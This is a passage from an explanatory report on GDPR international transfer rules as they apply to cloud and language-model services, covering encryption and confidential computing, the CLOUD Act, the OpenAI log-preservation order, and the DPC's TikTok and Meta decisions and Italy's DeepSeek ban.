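The EDPB's conditions are much harder to meet than that description suggests. The exporter must assess whether a foreign authority could identify people by combining the coded text with anything else it may have. An authority may be able to obtain records from other online services that show when somebody used them and from what device. If the insurer's customers connect directly to the provider's chatbot, their IP addresses could identify them even if the text contains no names. The insurer can prevent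 this by passing the messages through its own server.

The village vet would remain identifiable from what she says about her work, which the model might need to answer her question. Pseudonymisation therefore suits short, standard forms better than recorded conversations. It also reduces what an ordinary data leak would reveal, so it can be worth doing even where it does not satisfy the EDPB. (Federated learning keeps the original records at home too, but the updates that leave can still reveal them.)

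### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with numbers that it cannot read. Suppose the insurer encrypts 3 and 4 and sends the encrypted values abroad. The provider multiplies them without learning the two numbers or their product. The insurer then decrypts the result and gets 12.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying and adding, so in principle the provider can run a whole model on encrypted data. The provider has to approximate other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, using additions and multiplications. Every operation also adds a little random error to the encrypted values, and the provider has to run a slow procedure to reduce this error before it spoils the answer.

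Running a language model on encrypted text is still very slow. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used graphics processors to run a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text. One run took 37.3 seconds, whereas a graphics processor can do the same work on unencrypted text in a fraction of a second. Commercial chatbots use far larger models and generate answers token by token. If each token took 37 seconds, a 100-token answer would take about an hour.

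Where the method is fast enough, it should satisfy the EDPB, because the provider does not need the unencrypted text and the insurer keeps the only key, as in the first use case. An insurer could perhaps use it to sort claims letters into categories overnight. Fine-tuning is less realistic because it repeats the calculation for every example in the training file.

In the fifth use case, the insurer hides the text another way, by splitting each transcript into parts that are meaningless separately. Two providers in different countries then compute on the parts together without seeing each other's. Such methods can require the computers to exchange very large amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues reported that an earlier system relying on such exchanges needed more than 370 times as much traffic as theirs. The insurer would also have to choose countries whose agencies do not share what they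 collect, so the United States and the United Kingdom would be a poor pair.

### Confidential computing

The model needs readable text, but confidential computing is designed to hide that text from the company running the computer. The processor creates a sealed area of memory and encrypts everything that leaves it. The provider's administrators, and even the machine's operating system, can access only the encrypted version.

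Before sending anything, the insurer's computer runs a check called remote attestation. It requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running inside the sealed area. The chip signs the statement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. If the signature and the program are the expected ones, the insurer's computer releases the key that decrypts the transcripts.

Confidential computing slows processing much less than homomorphic encryption does. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) compared language models running on graphics processors with and without this protection. For most typical queries the slowdown was below 7%, and it almost disappeared with larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor.

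Researchers have broken such systems in several ways. Some exploit faults in the chip or its software. Others infer secrets by observing the chip from outside, for example by measuring how long operations take or tracking which parts of memory the program uses. A third method requires physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000, including a device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips, to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Somebody with those keys could forge the signed statement and persuade a customer to send data to an unprotected machine.

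Chip manufacturers generally reply that their products do not promise protection against someone with physical access to the server. That limit is reasonable if the insurer is worried about burglars, but this measure is meant to keep the data from the provider, which owns the server. To get the data this way, an authority would have to make the provider attack its own machine. A court's power to order that is much less clear than its power to order the provider to copy a file it can already open.

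The insurer also has to trust the program inside the sealed area. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is harmless. A chat service could still log every prompt, so somebody independent would need to inspect the code.

None of the EDPB's seven use cases covers confidential computing. The EDPB objects to ordinary encryption because the provider has the keys, and a provider using confidential computing could argue that it does not. A data protection authority could answer that the text still exists in readable form on a computer in a third country. The provider's argument looks good if the main worry is a routine legal demand, but less so if the destination country's intelligence agency is willing to interfere with hardware.

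### Storage, processing and access

An "EU region" may refer only to where the provider stores the files. The model might run elsewhere, since some services send prompts to another region when the nearest one is busy, and support staff may log in from a third location. A service "hosted in France" could store the insurer's transcripts in Paris but send its prompts to Virginia and let an engineer in Bangalore read the error reports.

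Large providers have begun to promise to process data in Europe as well as store it there. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records testimony that representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave under oath to an inquiry of France's lower house in May 2026. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, described an "EU Data Boundary", completed in 2025, under which the company aims to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association. That area includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA but has an adequacy decision.

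If storage, processing and access all stay in the EEA, there is no routine transfer, and the insurer avoids most of the work that Chapter V requires. But a foreign government may still have power over the company that owns the data centre. (TikTok's Project Clover, which keeps European users' data in European data centres, raises a similar question about its Chinese parent.)

### The US CLOUD Act

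In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not extend to another country, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The Act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

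A company has possession or custody of files on servers it runs. It also controls files held by someone else if it has a legal right to obtain them, and some US courts find control if it can obtain them in practice. A US parent whose engineers can log in to its Irish subsidiary's servers would find it hard to deny that it controls the files on them. Its argument is stronger if the subsidiary runs separate systems that the parent cannot open, although a court might ask whether the parent could order the subsidiary to supply the files.

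The authorities need a warrant from an American judge to obtain the content of communications, and the judge must find good reason to expect evidence of a crime within US jurisdiction. Richard points out that the Act can also apply to European companies with American customers, so choosing a European provider may not remove the risk entirely. Section 702, the surveillance law described earlier, requires no such warrant and also applies to data on foreign servers.

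### What Article 48 adds

Article 48 of the GDPR gives foreign orders no force in the EU unless an international agreement supports them. A European company may still be able to comply voluntarily, because the article applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer".

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how a company in the EU should respond to a request from a foreign authority. Suppose an American prosecutor writes directly to the provider's Irish subsidiary. As a processor, the subsidiary must inform the insurer without undue delay and should follow its instructions, unless EU or national law forbids it from telling the insurer. If a treaty provides only for cooperation between governments, the subsidiary should generally refer the prosecutor to the competent national authority.

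If no agreement covers the request, disclosure needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a separate ground under Chapter V, and the foreign demand provides neither. If the request is for help finding an abducted child, the child's vital interests might justify disclosure. A company can rely on its own legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances, and the EDPB has found that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

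A prosecutor who knows the provider's structure would probably write to the US parent instead. The EDPB says that Article 48 does not apply in that case, even if the parent then asks its subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary's disclosure to its parent is still a transfer and needs both a legal basis and a ground under Chapter V. If the parent belongs to the DPF, the adequacy decision may supply the Chapter V ground, depending on its scope, but not the legal basis. If the parent can open the files itself, it might not ask the subsidiary at all.

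So Article 48 is weakest against the kind of order that an American cloud company is most likely to receive. It also does not stop an American court from making the order. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that an American court can order a party to a case to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids disclosing it. Judges may weigh the foreign country's interests first, but if they still order disclosure, the company must break one country's law or the other's.

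### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can create such a conflict without any government asking for data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced.

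According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025), the order covered temporary chats, answers sent through the API, and data that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or to comply with privacy law. If a person in Lyon deleted a conversation about her health, OpenAI would therefore have to keep it because of a dispute between two American companies.

In June 2025, OpenAI filed a formal objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), complaining that a court order forced it to abandon its promise to let users decide how long it kept their conversations. OpenAI also argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR, Dataconomy reports, but the district judge rejected its arguments, noting that its terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

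The parties negotiated the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the court approved on 9 October and which ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes this exception as a matter of privacy compliance.

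Europeans were therefore treated better than other users in the end, but apparently not at first. OpenAI had probably kept some European conversations for months after it would normally have deleted them, since otherwise the exception would have been unnecessary. The stipulation released the company from its duty to keep them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that the company no longer has to retain conversations from these countries, while the newspaper continued to demand other users' data from April to September 2025.

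It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke European law in the meantime. People can ask a company to erase their data under Article 17 of the GDPR, but the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. OpenAI could rely on that exception, though it is hard to justify applying it to millions of conversations that have nothing to do with newspapers. Article 48 would not have helped users much, because it concerns orders to transfer or disclose data, and this order told a company in the United States to keep it.

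The order might have affected an insurer using OpenAI's API, depending on the insurer's settings. Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand* lists the services outside the order: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API accounts with "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and answers. API customers with ordinary 30-day logs were not exempt. Agreeing on zero retention is much easier than encrypting a model's calculations, and it leaves less data that a court can order OpenAI to preserve, but it does not protect prompts while the model is processing them.

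### How often authorities obtain European data

A French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft on 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services (Heise, *Not sovereign*). They asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs in France, to guarantee under oath that this data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*). He also said this had never happened before, according to Kunert, who covered the hearing for The Register.

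Carniaux's answer described a legal obligation that every American provider has. Many headlines presented it as a broader admission that Microsoft's European data centres were useless. At the same hearing, his colleague Pierre Lagarde said that since January 2025 the company had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data would not leave the EU, even during processing. The two statements are compatible because the guarantee covers normal operations, while Carniaux was talking about court orders.

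Providers argue that such orders are rare and say they contest them. At the Assemblée nationale hearing in 2026, de Bilbao said that Microsoft had never given a European public administration's data to the US authorities. She said it had handed over one private company's data in the previous three years, but not where that company was based. Microsoft promises customers that it will challenge every request in court, and she said it had won a US case about an order under the foreign intelligence law. AWS's representative, Arnaud David, said that no request had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States.

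De Bilbao also observed that European governments have similar powers. Under the EU's 2023 e-evidence rules, an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. This makes it harder to condemn the CLOUD Act for its reach alone, although an American judge does not have to apply EU standards of necessity and proportionality.

American law restricts what providers may say about intelligence requests, which limits what their figures can show. Google's representative said that his company could publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. David maintained that AWS's reports also covered secret requests. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, who is also challenging the DPF in court, doubted that anyone could give exact numbers under such rules. He asked why the United States had passed these laws if the companies disclosed no data.

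The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what the companies would do after losing every appeal. Google's representative said the company complied with judges' orders in every country where it operated. The other two companies' representatives again cited their safeguards and their record, which Chatelain took to mean that they would comply as well. The evidence suggests that a criminal warrant for the insurer's transcripts is unlikely and that the provider might well resist one. It gives much less assurance about intelligence collection.

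### What sovereign clouds change

Companies use the term "sovereign cloud" for services with different owners. AWS launched its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It is physically separate from the company's other systems, only European staff operate it, and AWS says it could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* describes a similar offer from Microsoft, in which Europeans control access and customers control the encryption. Both services make it harder for their American parent companies to reach the data, which may help the parents argue that they do not control it, but the parents are still subject to American law.

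Other services also change who owns the operator. Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini and uses Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft neither owns shares in it nor runs it. S3NS uses Google's technology but is controlled by the French defence company Thales, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. An American warrant addressed to Microsoft or Google should not obtain any data from these services, provided that the supplier cannot access the data through updates or support work. The services still depend on their suppliers in other ways. According to PPC Land, Microsoft acknowledged that Bleu would suffer if its technological links with the United States were cut.

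France checks such claims through SecNumCloud, an ANSSI qualification that covers both security and protection from non-European laws. Google's representative accepted that his company could not obtain it in its own name because it is American. Richard, citing France's national audit office, reports that qualified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's unqualified ones. French law requires state bodies to use this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data, while private insurers can choose whether to use it. A bill before parliament would extend the requirement to larger local authorities.

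Some public bodies are choosing fully European suppliers instead. France had hosted its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data for research, on Microsoft's cloud since 2019. A witness quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026) said the hub had now chosen Scaleway, a French provider.

A protected server alone does not give the insurer a finished machine-learning service. In May 2026 the qualification of S3NS covered computing infrastructure and platforms, but not ready-made software. The insurer could rent such servers and run a downloaded model on them, so that neither the model's developer nor an American cloud company received its transcripts. It would then need its own staff to maintain the model, and it could not use commercial models available only through their developers' own services or those of American cloud companies.

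## What happens when a regulator acts against a company established in the EU?

TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it did not store European users' data in China, but that staff there could access it remotely. Cloud machine-learning services often work in a similar way, with servers in one country and support engineers in another. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered the company to end this access unless it could make the access lawful. By early December 2026, TikTok had not yet had to pay the fine or end the access.

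A regulator has a better chance of enforcing data protection law against TikTok than against a company like DeepSeek, which had no European subsidiary. TikTok belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance, but its main European establishment is in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can use all its powers.

### The inquiry into TikTok

The DPC opened the inquiry on its own initiative on 14 September 2021. It examined transfers from 29 July 2020 to 17 May 2023, the day it sent TikTok its provisional findings (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It sent a draft decision to the other European authorities in February 2025. None of them objected, so the EDPB had no dispute to settle, and the DPC adopted the decision on 30 April 2025.

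TikTok accepted that remote access from China was a transfer. China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses (SCCs) and supplementary measures.

#### Chinese law on state access

TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law covered the National Intelligence Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the Anti-Terrorism Law, among others. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and the security agencies, and the Anti-Terrorism Law extends that assistance to decryption. TikTok concluded that parts of this legal framework ruled out essential equivalence with EU law.

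TikTok nevertheless argued that its transfers were safe because, as it read Chinese law, the authorities could not lawfully compel anyone in China to hand over data stored outside the country. The data was on servers in Singapore and the United States, and staff in China could reach it only through a secure, authorised connection.

The DPC answered that remote access still involved processing the data on computers in China. If an engineer in Beijing opens a user's record, the engineer's computer has to receive and display it. TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice protected the data, so it could not choose suitable safeguards or verify that they worked.

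TikTok says that the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never given them any, according to RTÉ's *TikTok EU-China data transfers should be allowed during appeal, Supreme Court confirms*. The DPC found a breach of Article 46(1) without having to disprove this, because TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection.

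#### The fines and the orders

The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. TikTok's privacy policy of October 2021 did not name China or explain that staff there could open data stored elsewhere. TikTok corrected both omissions in December 2022, during the inquiry.

Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* explains how the DPC set TikTok's fine. The transfers were systematic and continuous, involved a very broad range of data and affected a very large number of people. The DPC counted users' loss of control over their data as damage, and judged TikTok highly negligent even though it had carried out transfer assessments.

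TikTok had six months to bring its processing into compliance. Otherwise it would have to suspend the transfers and stop processing any European data that was in China because of the remote access.

#### Data on servers in China

In April 2025, shortly before the DPC adopted its decision, TikTok disclosed that some European data had been stored on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry for years. The decision covers only remote access, but the DPC opened a second inquiry into the stored data on 4 July 2025.

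Even a regulator with full powers of investigation had relied on what the company said about where its data was. An insurer that asks a cloud provider the same question will probably have to rely on the provider's answer too.

### Project Clover

TikTok says the DPC did not take proper account of Project Clover, the company's programme for protecting European users' data. The programme includes data centres in Dublin and elsewhere in Europe, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. Reuters, in a report carried by VOV World, says TikTok began introducing the measures in 2023 and that they include independent monitoring of remote access. TikTok also pseudonymises some of the data its staff can see.

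The data centres do not resolve the DPC's objection, which was about people in China opening data held elsewhere. Monitoring would help detect an engineer who copied records without permission, but it would be less useful if the engineer had to obey a lawful order from the Chinese state.

Pseudonymisation is more promising, but it is an effective supplementary measure only if nobody in China can work out who the people are. Project Clover's value therefore depends on what the engineers see. Someone repairing a recommendation system may be able to work with coded viewing records, but replacing a username with a code does little to hide the identity of a user whose face appears in a video.

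The period the DPC examined ended in May 2023, so measures TikTok introduced that year could not excuse most of the infringement. They are much more relevant to whether TikTok should have to stop its transfers now.

### Why the transfers continued during the appeal

TikTok appealed to the Irish High Court on 27 May 2025. Under Irish law the appeal automatically suspended its duty to pay the fines, but not the orders on transfers, so TikTok asked the court to stay those orders.

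In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025), the judge, Rory Mulcahy, recorded TikTok's argument that compliance would cost billions of euros and disrupt its business, and that it could not recover most of the loss if it later won. The Irish Times reported that the court was told the losses would be $3bn (*DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told*, 2025). The DPC replied that continued transfers put at risk the fundamental rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly users in the EEA.

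TikTok and the DPC also disagreed about the legal test. TikTok wanted the ordinary Irish test, under which a company needs an arguable case and the court then looks for the solution with the least risk of injustice. The DPC wanted the stricter test that applies when a national court is asked to suspend an EU measure, which requires serious doubts about the measure's validity. The DPC argued that its decision was in effect a joint decision of all the European authorities, because they had all taken part in the procedure.

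On 13 November 2025 Mulcahy granted the stay, subject to conditions. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes him calling the evidence of TikTok's loss "robust" and the possible harm to fundamental rights "far from certain". A short delay therefore seemed less harmful than enforcing an order that might prove invalid.

Weighing the company's costs against the harm to users puts users at a disadvantage. A company can document its costs with invoices and forecasts, but people rarely find out that a foreign agency has read their data. If courts consider only harm that someone can demonstrate, the company will usually have the better evidence.

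The Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal on 30 April 2026. RTÉ reports that the High Court had already heard TikTok's main case, so the Supreme Court thought the stay should remain for the relatively short time until judgment.

The Supreme Court's ruling still helps the DPC in future cases. According to Matheson's *Raising the bar*, the court confirmed that a company seeking a stay of this kind must show a strong case. ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026) describes the test as applying to regulatory decisions of general effect that protect users of a service. A cloud provider that wants to continue forbidden transfers during an appeal may therefore need more than a large estimate of its losses.

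### The High Court's ruling of 3 June 2026

Five weeks later the High Court rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal and upheld both findings of infringement (2026 IEHC 347). Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning.

#### An adequate assessment

TikTok argued that *Schrems II* required an exporter only to satisfy itself that the data would have adequate protection abroad. The court thought this would be unworkable. It read Article 46 together with the GDPR's general accountability rules, which require a controller to be able to show that it complies. The judge reasoned that if an exporter has to assess the destination's law before a transfer, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment".

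A data protection authority may examine the exporter's assessment and decide whether it proves what the exporter claims. A gap in the assessment is enough to establish a breach, so the authority does not have to study the foreign country's law independently.

A regulator can reasonably expect the exporter to show that the destination is safe, because the exporter chose it and usually has staff or lawyers there who can explain the law. If the regulator had to prove what Chinese intelligence agencies do in practice, it could hardly ever enforce Article 46, because most of the evidence would be secret. This approach could punish a company for poor paperwork even if the destination turns out to be safe, but that objection is weak in TikTok's case, since its own assessment had found serious problems with Chinese law.

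The same rule would apply to the French insurer's transcripts. If the provider's Irish subsidiary assessed only whether Indian authorities can seize servers in India, and not what they can demand from an engineer with a login, a regulator could find a breach without commissioning its own study of Indian law.

#### Naming the country

Article 13(1)(f) requires a controller to tell people if it intends to transfer their data to a third country. TikTok pointed out that the article does not expressly require naming the country, and argued that listing countries would conflict with the duty to keep privacy notices concise. The court disagreed. TikTok's own policy of December 2022 had named the countries in clear language.

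The insurer's notice to callers should therefore name the United States and India, because mentioning only "affiliates outside the EEA" is not enough. It should also say that engineers in India can open data stored elsewhere, because the DPC also criticised TikTok for not disclosing this kind of remote access.

#### The two errors

The DPC lost on two points. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it had concluded, without giving reasons, that Project Clover's pseudonymisation and privacy measures did not justify a different approach to the orders.

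The court held that these errors did not affect the findings of infringement but might have affected the corrective orders. It therefore set those orders aside and told the DPC to reconsider which orders were appropriate for the breach of Article 46. The distinction makes sense because TikTok had already broken the law by transferring data on the basis of an inadequate assessment, and a later expert report could not change that. But whether it should stop the transfers depends on how well it protects the data today.

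No suspension order currently prevents TikTok's transfers, but the court did not declare them lawful. The findings cover only the period up to May 2023, and TikTok must still comply with Chapter V for all transfers since then.

### Did the court uphold the fines?

Press reports differed on what the High Court decided about TikTok's €530 million fine. The Next Web wrote that the court had upheld the fine but would still hear TikTok's challenge to the amount. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* states more clearly that the court upheld the DPC's entitlement to impose fines and left their amount for a further judgment.

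TikTok had disputed that entitlement in separate proceedings against the DPC, Ireland and the Attorney General. It argued that fines of this size were really criminal penalties, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025).

On 30 June 2026, Mulcahy (2026) gave a further judgment in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026 IEHC 419), but did not finally settle the amount of the fine. Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the EU Court of Justice would give guidance before the Irish court decided the appeal against the fine. On 29 July, the High Court referred four questions to the EU court about the GDPR's rules on fines (Article 83), according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge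 EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

So the High Court has neither confirmed nor cancelled the €530 million fine. The Court of Justice's answers will bind courts throughout the EU, so they could affect other large fines. The Court commonly takes more than a year to answer such references.

### What the DPC has done since

At the end of June, the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The DPC does not appear to have issued new orders by early December 2026.

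The regulator could order a suspension again with fuller reasons, or allow some access under stricter conditions. Either way, it will have to consider the third expert opinion and explain whether Project Clover protects the data well enough. TikTok could then appeal against the new decision.

In the second inquiry, the DPC has inspected TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald. It does not appear to have announced a result. TikTok's territoriality argument would be of little use in this inquiry, because it depended on the data being stored outside China.

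### Meta's €1.2 billion fine

In an earlier case, decided in May 2023, the DPC ordered Meta's Irish subsidiary to suspend transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States. Meta had continued these transfers under SCCs after *Schrems II*. The DPC found that the clauses and Meta's supplementary measures did not make up for the deficiencies in US surveillance law.

The DPC had originally proposed to suspend the transfers without a fine. Some other authorities objected, and in April 2023 the EDPB instructed the DPC to add a fine, which the DPC set at €1.2 billion. The EDPB also required the DPC to order Meta to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data it had already sent to the United States. Meta had six months to comply with that order and five months to suspend future transfers.

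In July 2023, before either deadline expired, the European Commission adopted the adequacy decision for the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). Meta joined the framework, which gave its transfers a new legal basis, so it never had to interrupt them. The adequacy decision did not make Meta's earlier transfers lawful, and the fine remained.

Meta challenged the DPC's decision in the Irish courts and asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. No court appears to have issued a final ruling upholding or cancelling the fine by early December 2026.

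If the Court of Justice struck down the DPF, Meta would again need another transfer tool. Before enforcing its 2023 order, the DPC would probably have to assess the safeguards that the United States has since put into effect, including the Data Protection Review Court. The Commission is unlikely to find China's protection adequate while the laws that TikTok's own assessment identified remain in force, so TikTok cannot expect an adequacy decision like the one for the DPF to permit its transfers.

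### Years, money and transfers

| | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry opened | September 2021 | August 2020 |
| Decision | April 2025 | May 2023 |
| Time from inquiry to decision | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Fine | €530 million | €1.2 billion |
| Fine collected by early December 2026 | None | Apparently none |
| Did the transfers stop? | No, because the courts first stayed and then set aside the order | No, because the DPF supplied a new legal basis |

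The figures for Meta do not cover the earlier years of the dispute. Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers in 2013, a decade before the fine.

Slow collection of fines is normal in Ireland. The DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 but had received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than half of one percent. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so companies are not defying the DPC by holding on to the rest. They do benefit from the delay, since €530 million earns about €16 million a year at an interest rate of 3%.

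The fines still have some effect before companies pay them. The Irish Times' *TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026) reports that the company's legal provisions, the money set aside for likely legal costs, had risen to more than €900 million. Long appeals seem to be a problem outside Ireland too, since Uber was still contesting its Dutch fine two years after the decision.

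The DPC has got quicker results by negotiating with companies that want to launch a product in Europe. According to McCann FitzGerald, the DPC required Meta and LinkedIn to improve transparency, use less data and protect people under 18 when training generative models on European users' data. It also reviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its European launch in July 2025 and obtained clearer information for users. The companies had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a dispute could have delayed their plans. But the DPC has not declared Meta's or LinkedIn's training lawful, and the changes did not require either company to keep data in Europe.

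### Compensation for individuals

People can also sue over an unlawful transfer without waiting for a regulator. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 in *Bindl v Commission*.

Thomas Bindl had visited the Commission's website for the Conference on the Future of Europe. In March 2022 he registered for an event through the Commission's login page and chose to sign in with Facebook. His browser then sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. At the time, Privacy Shield was no longer valid, the DPF did not yet exist, and the Commission had not put SCCs or any other safeguard in place.

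The court held the Commission responsible for the transfer because it had displayed the Facebook link and so created the conditions for it. This supports the view that a shop becomes a data exporter when it embeds an American chatbot in its website.

The court accepted that Bindl had suffered non-material damage because the transfer left him uncertain about what would happen to his data. He did not have to show that anyone had misused his address. The court rejected his claims about Amazon's delivery network, which the website also used. On one occasion his data had gone to a server in Munich, and on another he had caused the connection to an American server himself by making it appear that he was in the United States. The court also rejected his claim for €800 over the Commission's handling of his request for information.

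The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, so national courts do not have to award the same amount under the GDPR. But the two laws are similar enough to make the judgment a useful precedent for claimants.

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover €400, but EU law on collective actions allows a consumer organisation to claim for many people at once. If each of the French insurer's 200,000 transcripts concerned a different customer and a court awarded each customer €400, the total would be €80 million. The insurer could argue that customers must each prove their own damage, and that the uncertainty is slight if the provider has since deleted the files. A woman who had described an injury on the phone might reasonably worry more than a man whose IP address reached Facebook.

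## What can regulators do about a company with no presence in the EU?

Article 3 of the GDPR may apply to DeepSeek and Clearview AI even though they have no EU subsidiary, but an authority that finds a breach has no obvious way to make them pay a fine or stop. TikTok and Meta contest European fines in court because they have subsidiaries and money in Ireland that a regulator can eventually reach.

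### Why a fine stops at the border

Under international law, a country can make rules about what foreigners do abroad more freely than it can enforce them there. Italy may declare that its law binds a company in Hangzhou, but Italian inspectors cannot enter the company's offices or copy its servers without China's consent.

Courts generally do not collect another state's public penalties, so a regulator usually cannot rely on a court in the company's own country to collect the fine. US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and American courts still follow that rule. Most American states have adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments, which excludes fines. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which the EU has joined, excludes administrative matters and privacy.

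Compensation is different because the money goes to a person, not a state. A German who won damages against Clearview in a German court could ask an American court to enforce the judgment, but the American court would first have to accept that the German court had jurisdiction over a company with no office in Germany.

An authority can also pursue the company's assets in the EU, including any money owed to it there. This could work against a foreign service with European subscribers, because their payments pass through European companies. But DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Clearview denies having any customers in the EU.

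### What Article 50 has produced

The international cooperation that Article 50 calls for includes passing on complaints, helping with investigations and exchanging information, but not collecting fines.

Efforts to get help from foreign authorities in enforcing EU data protection law have had modest results. No agreement appears to oblige an American or Chinese authority to carry out a European regulator's order. In 2020 the Commission announced that it would seek permission from member states to negotiate enforcement agreements with third countries, and in 2022 the EDPB published a list of safeguards that such agreements should contain. The EDPB also works with authorities from places that have an adequacy decision, and together they have set priorities for 2027. China does not have an adequacy decision.

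The US Federal Trade Commission may help foreign regulators investigate conduct that is similar to what American law prohibits. Such help could be useful against an American company that hides what it does with Europeans' data. It would have added little in Clearview's case, because European authorities already knew what the company was doing.

### Italy's ban on DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked whether they had trained the model on personal data scraped from the web.

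DeepSeek answered the next day. According to Christakis and Raj, it said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it prohibited the companies from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation.

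DeepSeek already had registered users in Italy, which weakened its denial that EU data protection law applied to it. In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection could also point to the app's German description in the app stores and to a chatbot that worked in German. Christakis reports that every authority that considered DeepSeek's denial rejected it.

The Garante also criticised DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was available only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. It objected to storage in China under Article 32, the security duty, which avoided the dispute over whether direct collection is a transfer.

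#### What the ban achieved

The Garante's order binds DeepSeek but does not by itself block access to its website. The GDPR gives authorities corrective powers over controllers and processors, and an internet provider that merely carries a user's conversations with DeepSeek is neither a controller nor a processor of that data. To make internet providers block the site, an authority would probably need a power under another law. Even then, users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

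DeepSeek withdrew the app before the ban, when it had received only a list of questions. The withdrawal probably kept out more new users than the order did, since most people look for a chatbot in an app store. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Christakis, Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

The ban was still in force in March 2026, and the authority does not appear to have lifted it by early December 2026. The authority put the ban first in its review of 2025, Garante Privacy (2026), published in July 2026.

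### Many investigations and one representative

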